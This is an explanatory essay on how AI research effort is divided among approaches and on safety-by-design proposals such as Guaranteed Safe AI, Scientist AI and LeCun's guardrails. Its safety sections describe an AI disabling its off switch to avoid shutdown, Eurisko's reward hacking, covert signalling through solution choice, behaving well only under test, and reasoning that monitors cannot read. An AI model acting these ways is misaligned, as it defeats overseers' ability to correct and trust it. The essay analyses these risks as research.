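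Both models assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested what happens without that knowledge. It simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one with equal rewards. The hard project needed more people, and most scientists chose it when they could all see each other's choices. When each scientist could see the choices of only about 37 percent of the others, most chose the easy project. Below about 13 percent, nobody worked on the hard one.

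This happened because the scientists counted only the colleagues they could see. The easy project looked less crowded than it was, so each of them overestimated how much they would add to it.

Muldoon and Weisberg then gave the scientists different beliefs about how difficult each project was. As a result, between 1 and 12 percent of them chose the wrong project. This was usually the easy one, although in a community of 50 it was the hard one. Muldoon and Weisberg expected the priority rule to make overcrowding on the easy project worse, perhaps leaving nobody on a project with a low chance of success.

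The first of these results probably applies only weakly to AI. A scientist in the simulation may not realise that a project is crowded, but anyone who follows AI conferences or funding news knows that language model research is. Pay, citations and suitable hardware better explain the crowding.

Muldoon and Weisberg's more serious criticism is that a research programme doesn't have an 80 or 30 percent chance of success the way a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Phlogiston chemistry could never have explained how chemicals react, however many people worked on it. The percentages are bets, and people can reasonably make different ones. Someone who thinks program synthesis has a 20 percent chance of leading to general intelligence and someone who thinks it has a 1 percent chance can run the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive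 Labor* describes an alternative model in which scientists don't know the payoffs in advance. They explore a landscape where each point is an approach, and learn how good an approach is by trying it.

Expert opinion is a limited guide to which approaches will succeed. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, respondents could choose any number of research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9 percent, followed by two other approaches based on human thinking or the brain. Artificial neural networks came fourth, with 39.6 percent. A research budget based on this ranking would have given three other approaches more money than neural networks just as deep learning was taking off.

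Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions matter as well as individual incentives, because scientists can't easily switch from one method to another. Even knowing each approach's odds of success, an expert in training large networks would need time to become useful at program synthesis. The mix of approaches therefore depends partly on what universities taught years earlier.

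### The value of slower communication

The models so far treat the odds as fixed, but researchers also learn from one another's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities that had to find the better of two methods by trying them. In each round, researchers used the method they thought was better and shared their results with their contacts. Communities in which everyone shared with everyone else settled on a method sooner, but more often chose the worse one.

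Suppose an old method is known to work 50 percent of the time, and a new one really works 55 percent of the time. In 20 trials of the new method, there is a 25 percent chance of nine successes or fewer, which would make it look worse than the old one. If everyone learns of this at once, they may all drop the new method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the news spreads slowly, some people will still be testing the new method when better results come in.

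Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that slower communication helped only in a narrow set of cases, when the community was small, the experiments produced little data, or the two methods were nearly equal. In the example, too, running 1,000 trials instead of 20 lowers the chance that the new method would look worse to below 0.1 percent, so there is no reason to delay sharing the results.

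Most comparisons in deep learning probably fall outside that narrow range, because researchers can test two versions of a network on thousands of examples and repeat the test within days. Comparing whole approaches is different. Most of the alternatives have had only a few well-funded attempts, and one disappointing result could persuade everyone to abandon an approach. Even so, Zollman's result is a weak argument for secrecy, because a laboratory that hides its failures may avoid discouraging others but also lets them repeat its mistakes.

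### Resilience, inclusion and recombination

In the models, variety is valuable only because it raises the chance of reaching a shared goal. In practice, there are three reasons to want variety: resilience, inclusion and the recombination of ideas.

Resilience means having something to fall back on if the dominant approach runs into a problem such as a technical limit, a shortage of suitable data or an interruption in the supply of GPUs. An alternative can be a useful fallback even if it is worse in normal conditions, as long as it doesn't depend on the same resources. A new kind of neural network that runs on the same chips, for example, wouldn't help much in a chip shortage.

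Inclusion means serving people whose needs the dominant approach neglects. Klinger and colleagues recommend work on techniques for fields where data is scarcer and the stakes are high. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues for pursuing several goals as well as several approaches, and suggests sharing computing resources more evenly among them. It also calls for users, data annotators, experts from other fields and people affected by AI to help choose the goals. It warns of a "Goal Lottery", in which researchers exclude some goals arbitrarily or too early.

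But different goals don't always need different approaches. A hospital that wants to detect a rare disease might do well with an ordinary neural network adapted to its scans. Inclusion is a reason to pursue an alternative to deep learning only when deep learning is the obstacle, for instance because the hospital has too little data for any network or needs a diagnosis that doctors can check step by step.

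Recombination may be the strongest of the three reasons, because it has worked repeatedly. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which came from an older tradition. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) note in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* that many techniques researchers now use to make deep networks more efficient came from earlier approaches. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of approaches. Three approaches make three pairs, and six make 15, though most pairs will probably be useless.

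Recombination depends on researchers looking for old algorithms, even though anyone can look them up. The neglect of Paul Werbos's thesis on backpropagation suggests that a field with too few researchers can miss an idea that is already in the library. Recombination could help the field without the alternatives winning, since deep learning companies may get most of the benefit by absorbing their rivals' best ideas.

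### The case from the computing societies

Jensen and colleagues wrote their paper for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which promotes long-range computing research in the United States. They held roundtables with AAAI fellows and other AI researchers in early 2025 and looked for research directions that were possible but not necessarily likely. Each direction had to include a method as well as a goal.

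Jensen and colleagues point out that symbolic systems, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each dominated AI for a time before something else took over. A successful approach keeps researchers busy exploiting it, and its limits often become visible only later. The US government supported neural networks for decades as part of a portfolio of approaches, without knowing that they would succeed. Companies compete to release products, so Jensen and colleagues don't expect them to do enough risky long-term research. They conclude that the field should exploit deep learning and explore alternatives at the same time.

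History supports the modest version of this argument, that funders should keep some money for unproven ideas. It gives less support to the paper's claim that another shift is "virtually inevitable", because a few past shifts don't show that more must follow. The paper also doesn't count how many ideas in the government's portfolio failed. In a later discussion reported by the Computing Community Consortium (2025), Jensen went further and said that every advance in AI had come from exploring ideas outside the dominant paradigm. The transformer is a counterexample, because researchers developed it when deep learning was already dominant.

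Some of the paper's evidence is also out of date. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the limits of language models with a planning test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and a 2023 study of causal reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned its way through them. The claim about companies also needs qualifying, because investors have given billions of dollars to new laboratories without products.

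The six directions in the paper differ in how far they would take the field from deep learning:

| Direction | Main change | Relation to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Adds logic and explicit knowledge | Hybrid |
| Neuromorphic AI | Chips that imitate neurons and use less power | Depends on how the system learns |
| Embodied AI | Learning through a physical body or a realistic simulation | Can use neural networks throughout |
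| Multi-agent AI | Several specialised agents that cooperate | Can use LLMs as the agents |
| Human-centred AI | Systems with social skills that work with people | Depends on the method |
| Quantum AI | Quantum computers for search and simulation | Depends on the method |

Of the six directions, only neuro-symbolic AI requires a change in how a system represents knowledge. Jensen and colleagues' sources on multi-agent AI include Anthropic's description of its own research system, so a frontier laboratory was already using that approach. Funding all six would broaden AI research, but it might do little to protect the field against a weakness in neural networks.

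AAAI's 2025 report, the work of a panel of 24 researchers, also devotes one of its 17 topical chapters to the diversity of research approaches (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). The chapter on reasoning gives a practical example of a different approach in formal solvers, which reach conclusions that are guaranteed to follow from their premises. They check computer chips, software and communications protocols for errors, and can test whether small changes to an input will fool a neural network. AAAI says that such methods are much less fashionable than generative AI but remain important in these applications.

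Of the people who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 76.9 percent rated combining reasoning with learning as very important. This supports hybrids more than separate rival approaches. But building a hybrid requires people who understand both parts, so hybrids would eventually become harder to build if the field stopped training experts in formal reasoning.

### Diluted computing power and weak ideas

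The most common practical objection is that spreading effort leaves every approach with too little computing power, but the amounts are now too small for this to matter much. If the frontier laboratories had also received the money that went to the new laboratories pursuing general intelligence, and had used it to make their training runs about 4 percent larger, their models' loss would have fallen by only about 0.2 percent on the 2020 curve.

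Splitting the computing power for one language model's training run equally among ten approaches would raise the model's loss by about 12 percent, and the other nine approaches might still have too little computing power for a proper test. Losing a dozen skilled researchers could also slow a frontier laboratory more than losing a little computing power would.

Klinger and colleagues note that the idea of a global AI race encourages countries to focus on today's leading technology, because the benefits of exploring other approaches may come much later and may go to someone else. A country could therefore agree that the world needs more approaches and still prefer that other countries fund them.

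A second objection is that variety can keep bad ideas alive. Kitcher thought it was useful for Joseph Priestley and a few others to give phlogiston every chance, even if Priestley was unreasonable to persist for so long. Supporting a handful of eighteenth-century chemists cost society very little, but expert systems and Cyc were far more expensive.

Kitcher offers a way to think about when to stop. In his model of two rival theories, exactly one of which is true, dividing the researchers is better if

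$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

$q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that each theory is true, and $p$ is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Having everyone work on the true theory is worth $u_1$, and having everyone work on the false one loses the same amount. Settling the question after dividing the researchers is worth a smaller amount, $u_2$. Suppose $u_1$ is 10, $u_2$ is 6 and $p$ is 0.5, so the left side is 3. If the odds are 55 to 45, the right side is 1 and the researchers should divide. If the odds are 80 to 20, the right side is 6 and they should all work on the more probable theory. AI approaches aren't strictly true or false, but the same reasoning applies, so the stronger the reasons for confidence in deep learning, the less researchers gain by dividing their effort.

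The more effort an approach has received, the more its failure should lower those odds. In the worked example, B starts with a 30 percent chance of being workable. If ten people try it and fail, that chance falls only to 21 percent, because ten people would often fail even with a workable idea. If 60 people try and fail, it falls to 2 percent. Giving many approaches a little money each can therefore let weak ideas persist, since none gets a test that could rule it out. AXIOM, for example, was left untested on large problems when VERSES AI collapsed. It would be better to fund fewer alternatives, give each enough for a serious attempt, and agree in advance on what would count as failure.

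### Automated research inside the frontier laboratories

AI systems that do research could make separate teams less necessary. A frontier laboratory might be able to explore program synthesis by assigning the work to AI agents, and stop them if nothing came of it, instead of hiring specialists or moving its best people. Coding agents built with deep learning have already written successful symbolic solvers, so they can contribute to an approach that competes with deep learning.

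Kitcher's model implies that exploration is more worthwhile when research labour is abundant. If AI assistance increased the number of researchers from 100 to 1,000, putting them all on A would give an 80 percent chance of success, the maximum for A. A 700/300 split would give 86 percent. The increase would strengthen the case for pursuing several approaches but weaken the case for housing them in several organisations.

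However, a thousand agents based on the same model have learned from the same data and may overlook the same ideas. If their judgements about which projects are promising have a correlation of 0.1, averaging all 1,000 reduces error only about as well as averaging ten independent judgements. Human researchers influence one another too, but they have had different teachers and careers. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), a paper on designing institutions for populations of autonomous research agents, cites Kitcher's article, and his question applies directly to such agents. If they all rate projects in the same way and each picks the one it rates highest, they will all pick the same project.

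Agents also still need computing power to run experiments. Trying 500 new learning rules on small problems may take little, but finding out whether the best one works at the scale of a modern language model takes a large cluster of chips. The laboratory would have to take that computing power away from its main product. A company in a close race might reasonably refuse, even if its agents had found a promising result.

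A separate team with its own money can make that decision differently, and it may look for ideas that the frontier laboratory's agents would miss. Automated research therefore replaces separate teams most easily where small experiments are informative and a computer can check the results. Program synthesis often meets both conditions, but a new way of training very large models meets neither until someone pays for a large test.

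## Whether systems built another way would be safer

Supporters of other approaches often recommend them for safety as well as for progress. Belle and Marcus recommend hybrids partly for uses where people need to trust the system. LeCun says that a system built to his design would be controllable in a way that LLMs aren't. These claims are hard to compare because "safer" can refer to at least four properties:

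- Readability: people can find out how the system reaches its answers.
- Provability: someone can prove that its behaviour stays within stated limits.
- Explicit goals: developers write down what the system pursues, instead of hoping that training will instil it.
- Correctability: people can repair a fault without causing others, and can switch the system off.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A chess program, for example, has an explicit goal, but nobody can follow the millions of positions it examines before a move.

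| System | Readable | Provable | Explicit goals | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | Its text, partly; its weights, hardly | Only at very small sizes | No, training shapes them indirectly | By more training, with side effects |
| Short program | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes, line by line |
| Program with a million lines | Any line, but not the whole | Sometimes, with great effort | Usually | Yes, but changes interact |
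| JEPA planner with a written cost | Its actions, but not its predictions | Only at very small sizes | Yes, in the cost | The cost easily, the network by retraining |

Verification tools work well on programs that are short or that split into parts the tools can check separately. Chaudhuri points out that neural networks are not short and don't split this way, so researchers have verified only fairly small ones.

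### Programs that people can read

Short programs have an advantage here. Chaudhuri describes methods that learn a robot's control rules as pure programs, which standard tools can check for properties such as stability. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes turning a network into a program and then proving that the program is correct. In his example, a network learned to add numbers, and an automated method rewrote it as Python code. A proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof relied on an exact definition of addition, and there is no such definition of a good contract summary.

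The advantage shrinks as programs grow. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need almost a year to read a million lines, and would still not know how the lines interact. At the same speed, reading Cyc's 30 million rules would take about 28 years. A large program is still easier to investigate than a network, but nobody understands the whole of either.

Readable code can also misbehave in ways that people now associate with neural networks. Before Cyc, Doug Lenat wrote Eurisko, a symbolic program that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. Each rule had a score that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule soon had almost the highest score possible. Lenat found that it waited for other rules to discover something valuable and then added its own name to the list of discoverers.

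Researchers now call this reward hacking. Eurisko had no neural network, but the problem arose because it searched for high scores on a measure that didn't quite match what Lenat wanted. Lenat could read the rule and watch what it did, which helped him identify the problem but didn't prevent it. A similar trick inside an LLM would be spread across its weights.

Explicit goals don't guarantee that people can correct a system either. Suppose a symbolic planner earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and calculates a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 8 points. If it loses 1 point for disabling the switch, doing so raises its expected score to 9, so it will disable the switch. An engineer could see this in the plan and forbid it, but would also have to anticipate every other way of avoiding shutdown.

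### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues including Bengio, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to prove things about AI systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. If the world model is right, a verifier can then prove that the AI meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

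For example, suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. In the world model, the robot moves at most half a metre per step, and the specification requires its distance from the wall to stay above zero. When the robot is within a metre of the wall, a simple rule backs it away. Otherwise the network chooses the move. From more than a metre away, even the worst move leaves the robot more than half a metre from the wall, and the simple rule then takes control. The proof holds for every move the network could choose, so the verifier doesn't need to examine the weights. Chaudhuri describes research that verifies partly neural programs this way, treating the network's output as an arbitrary choice.

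The robot is a hybrid, but ordinary deep learning can do the difficult part of its work. Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately leave open how developers build the main AI. Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore a reason to support research on verification, but not necessarily to replace neural networks.

Their case against relying on tests is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, yet users got around the chatbot's safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95 percent confident that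 the rate is lower than that. Even then, the result would apply only while traffic stayed as it was during the test, and other drivers might become more aggressive as they got used to automated cars. This method would not work at all for a system that can recognise a test and behave well only during it.

The proposal allows different degrees of rigour. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or a model that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues don't think the least rigorous versions count as guarantees. They also allow mixing levels of rigour, such as using a strict model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

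### How accurate the world model must be

The main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that flaws in the lander's code would not make its software fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a bad transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Since about half of all such missions have failed, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

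Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. A model can support a proof by predicting that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. This is a good answer, but the vaguer the model, the fewer actions can be proved safe. In the warehouse, engineers could allow for wet floors by assuming that a step might carry the robot two metres. The proof would then cover wet floors, but the network could steer only when the robot was more than two metres from every wall, which would keep it out of narrow aisles. If engineers allow for enough possibilities, the only provably safe action may be to do nothing. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, thought it "risible" to claim that approximations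 of this kind could be both correct and useful.

The length of a task matters too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

over $n$ steps. With a 0.1 percent chance of error per step, that gives 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. A robot that takes ten steps a second would reach 1,000 in less than two minutes.

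Ammann therefore suggests proving safety over short periods and adding a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If they diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup can still bring the system to safety from wherever the main AI leaves it. The guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks, so the same commenter went too far in objecting that a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary. But the backup needs a safe action to take, such as stopping a warehouse robot, and it couldn't undo a damaging email that the AI had already sent.

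Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This is their weakest reply, because the dangerous system's world model might exist only in its weights, where no person could audit it. They acknowledge elsewhere that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate.

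Machines that synthesise DNA are a useful hard case because both sides discuss them. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann thinks a much narrower check would be enough, because a virus can't infect people if none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. She accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies. However, it covers only viruses that infect people, so it would miss one that attacks crops.

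Steve Omohundro, another original author, gave a better answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would be proven to make nothing else. The proof would cover only the machine, which engineers can design to be easy to verify, so nobody would have to model a human body. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk prompted some of Ammann's replies, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a more general proof would need biology far beyond present knowledge, but this objection doesn't apply to an approved list.

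### Specifications and people

Someone also has to decide what the proof should show. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should set acceptable levels of risk, ideally by collective deliberation. Ammann adds that a specification needn't contain all human values, because it can list conditions the system must avoid. For an electricity grid, engineers can specify a safe range of voltages. If there isn't enough power for everyone, though, somebody must also decide whether to cut off a factory or a suburb first, and proving that the system follows that decision wouldn't make the decision fair.

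People can at least inspect and dispute an explicit specification. Developers of LLMs also write down principles for their models, but Ammann points out that it isn't clear how those principles affect what a model does.

Safety is also harder to prove when the system's surroundings include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This could work for the warehouse robot. If workers can walk in any direction at up to two metres per second, engineers can calculate how much space the robot has to leave. But someone who asks a chatbot a question could use the answer in almost any way, including to harm others. If the model of that person includes every possible reaction, hardly any answer can be proved safe.

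Ammann recommends the method for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She concedes that it isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The concession is large because conversation is the main use of LLMs. The method therefore offers little protection against an AI that manipulates the people who talk to it, unless those people never see its output directly.

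For that situation, Ammann proposes accepting only solutions that are provably correct and provably unique. An AI that can choose among 1,000 equally good delivery schedules can hide about 10 bits of information in its choice, because $2^{10}$ is roughly 1,000. If only one schedule is acceptable, the AI can either provide it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a unique solution, but engineers could often narrow the choice by adding a rule for breaking ties.

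Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developing only such software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Developers who want guarantees would have to give up most of what makes LLMs profitable, while their rivals would not.

### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

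In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon be able to do much of the team's planned work. He also thought he would probably have rejected all the applicants. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser.

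*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity suits verification because both the system being verified and its environment are largely made of code. An earlier American military programme showed that verified software, even on a helicopter designed to carry a crew, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. But the proofs required a lot of labour. AI agents could do much of that work without having to be trusted, because a small and thoroughly tested program can check each proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified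 firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Progress in deep learning has therefore helped the programme but narrowed it. Better LLMs make proofs easier to write, but they have left less time to build a gatekeeper that could contain the most capable systems. If the firewall works, it will show that AI can help make software safer, but not that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of an AI that works with people.

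### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio agrees that safety should come from design, but his main proposal changes what the AI is trying to do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from agency, meaning the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without acting to influence them. It could help researchers, or serve as a guardrail that estimates how much harm another AI's planned action would cause.

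Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars to a project that uses LawZero's model, and that Germany has promised €100 million.

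*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. The design first changes how the training data is represented. An LLM trained on the sentence "this pill cures colds" learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that a certain advertiser made this claim on a certain date, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate question. It could therefore learn that people lie, boast or fear death without learning to do these things itself.

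A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data. Training rewards it only for matching the probabilities that the data and its starting assumptions imply, not for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. For difficult questions, a second network proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. People can read these statements, unlike the weights that produced them.

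Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to check whether the answer could cause harm. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 1 percent chance of some harm if the system says nothing and a 5 percent chance if it answers. Answering would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2. If the operators allow the odds to double at most, the system withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that nothing in the training pushes the Predictor towards that combination. Suppose a disaster would happen only if the Predictor badly understated the risk in 20 separate answers, and each error had a 10 percent chance. The chance of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$ if the errors were independent, but could be close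 to 10 percent if they had a common cause.

The argument depends on how likely such a common cause is. The proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training might produce, and the paper gives reasons to believe this but no measurements from a trained system. A gap in the data could also lead the Predictor to consistently underestimate the danger of a new toxin. Bengio and colleagues exclude such errors and deliberate misuse from the guarantee. They also specify what converting the training data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it. Deciding whether a sentence reports a measurement or repeats someone's opinion is a hard problem.

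Even an honest prediction can affect events. If many voters trusted the system, a forecast that one candidate would win could help that candidate. The 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. This removes the system's incentive to make its forecast come true, but people might still act on the answer.

A bigger problem is that many customers want agents. A system that only predicts can't book a flight or repair a program. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, readable code take such actions, with the Predictor checking them. But if the code queries the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries it out, the combined system is an agent. Its safety then depends on the guardrail, which must be able to understand the plan. Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's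 *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore need computing power close to a frontier laboratory's, which is more than its present funding can buy.

The design stays within deep learning but trains neural networks for a different objective and on differently labelled data. Its main promise is that people could correct the system, since a system with no preferences about the future has no reason to resist being changed. If Bengio is right, the danger in today's LLMs comes from what developers train them to do, and replacing gradient descent would not fix it.

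### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun wants to keep AI systems agentic but make their goals explicit. In a 2022 position paper, he described an agent that assigns a cost to each future its world model predicts. Engineers write part of the cost by hand, and training can't change that part. A neural network called the critic learns to predict costs further ahead. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

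LeCun has since proposed adding guardrails as further terms in the cost function. One term, for instance, would assign a very high cost to a household robot swinging its arm near people while holding a knife. Users can sometimes persuade an LLM to act against its training, but in LeCun's design, words alone wouldn't remove a term from the cost function.

That would be a real improvement, though it leaves open what to write. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay on LeCun's plan that nobody knows how to write a cost that would make a very capable agent care about people. Suppose engineers add a cost for seeing distress on someone's face. The agent could lower it by helping the person, but also by looking away or locking the person out of the room. Lenat had the same problem with Eurisko's scores, but LeCun's system could do much more damage.

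LeCun usually replies that engineers will improve the guardrails gradually, the way they made jet engines reliable. This is plausible for the robot with the knife, because its mistakes would be visible and limited. It is less reassuring for an agent that could hide its mistakes or prevent people from changing its cost function, because engineers can't learn from a failure if they don't notice it or don't survive it.

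The cost also depends on what the world model predicts. A rule against swinging a knife near people works only if the system locates the people correctly, and V-JEPA 2's best-scoring actions weren't always the correct ones. Rare errors matter more when a planner searches through many plans. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail misses 2 percent of the harmful ones, so two get through. If those two are shortcuts, they will have the lowest cost and the planner will choose one of them.

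Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once the robot is far enough from everyone, it gains nothing by finding a stranger way to lower its cost function. LeCun's guardrails could take this form too, and would then need the same proofs and accurate world models as Guaranteed Safe AI.

### Reasoning that people can read

When LLMs work on a hard problem, they write out intermediate steps in ordinary language. A person or another AI can monitor this text for signs of a harmful plan, such as a note about how to disable a test. Many of the alternatives would lack this safety advantage. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work for each token. On a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

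*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, argued that the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning is valuable but fragile. Developers could lose it by training models in ways that make the text less informative, or by choosing designs that reason in internal representations instead of text. In late 2026, people can still read much of the reasoning of leading models, but the text can be terse and doesn't always show what determined the answer.

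V-JEPA 2's planner makes its predictions as lists of numbers, so an engineer can see which action it chose and how that action scored, but not what it predicted would happen in the room. A more capable planner of the same design could evaluate a plan to deceive someone without producing any text for a monitor to read. Its goals would be clearer than an LLM's because its objective is written down, but its reasoning would be harder to follow. Which system is safer would depend on whether the objective was right, since a monitor is most useful when the objective is wrong.

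Scientist AI and program synthesis could remain partly readable, because their intermediate results are statements or programs. But people can't always tell what the symbols mean. The Neural Language Interpreter, for example, invents its own programming language, and researchers had to run experiments to find out what the tokens did.

### How much companies have studied safety by design

Frontier laboratories have published little on building systems that are safe by design. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts each paper into the category that fits best, based mostly on the title and abstract.

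| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpreting what happens inside networks | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| All other topics | 9 |

The companies mostly tried to make deep learning safer rather than replace it. The 19 papers on interpretation, for example, describe research that aims to make a network readable by finding in its weights concepts that people can understand. If that research succeeds, symbolic systems will lose part of their advantage.

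The count is now out of date. It ends almost a year before LawZero's launch, and companies have since published more on topics that had almost no entries, such as models that researchers deliberately train to deceive. It also leaves out unpublished work. Only a new count with the same categories could show whether safety by design is still as rare.

The companies may have published few papers on safety by design because their researchers judged it unpromising, so the small number doesn't show that they neglected a good idea. But Delaney and colleagues also looked at the companies' incentives, including reputation, regulation and making products more useful, and didn't expect them to favour safety by design much more in future. They concluded that this research might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. ARIA's programme and LawZero both depend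 on such support.

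## What a sudden change of approach would do to safety preparations

Frontier laboratories have done most of their safety research on the kinds of model they already build. Suppose a team elsewhere, with a dozen employees and no product or revenue, finds a way to train an equally capable model on a hundredth of the data, which is Core Automation's goal. The law might not require the team to take any special precautions, and much of the existing safety research might not help it choose ones that work.

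### A model below the threshold

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of data. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. A model of the same size trained on a hundredth of the data would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is half of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, developers of models above the threshold have to assess risks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Below it, they mainly have to document the model and respect copyright. The article also objects that an efficient design below the threshold could be more dangerous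 than an inefficient one just above it.

However, a system that learns from less data doesn't always need less computation. If the new learner had to go over its data more than twice, the run would exceed 10²⁵ operations. If it needed 100 passes, it would use as much computation as Grok 4. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system generates much of its own data.

The team would fall even further short of the thresholds in American state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, covers developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York based its RAISE Act on California's framework. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory could raise a billion dollars,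 as AMI Labs did, and still fall below the revenue threshold.

| Rule | What triggers it | Would it cover the team? |
|---|---|---|
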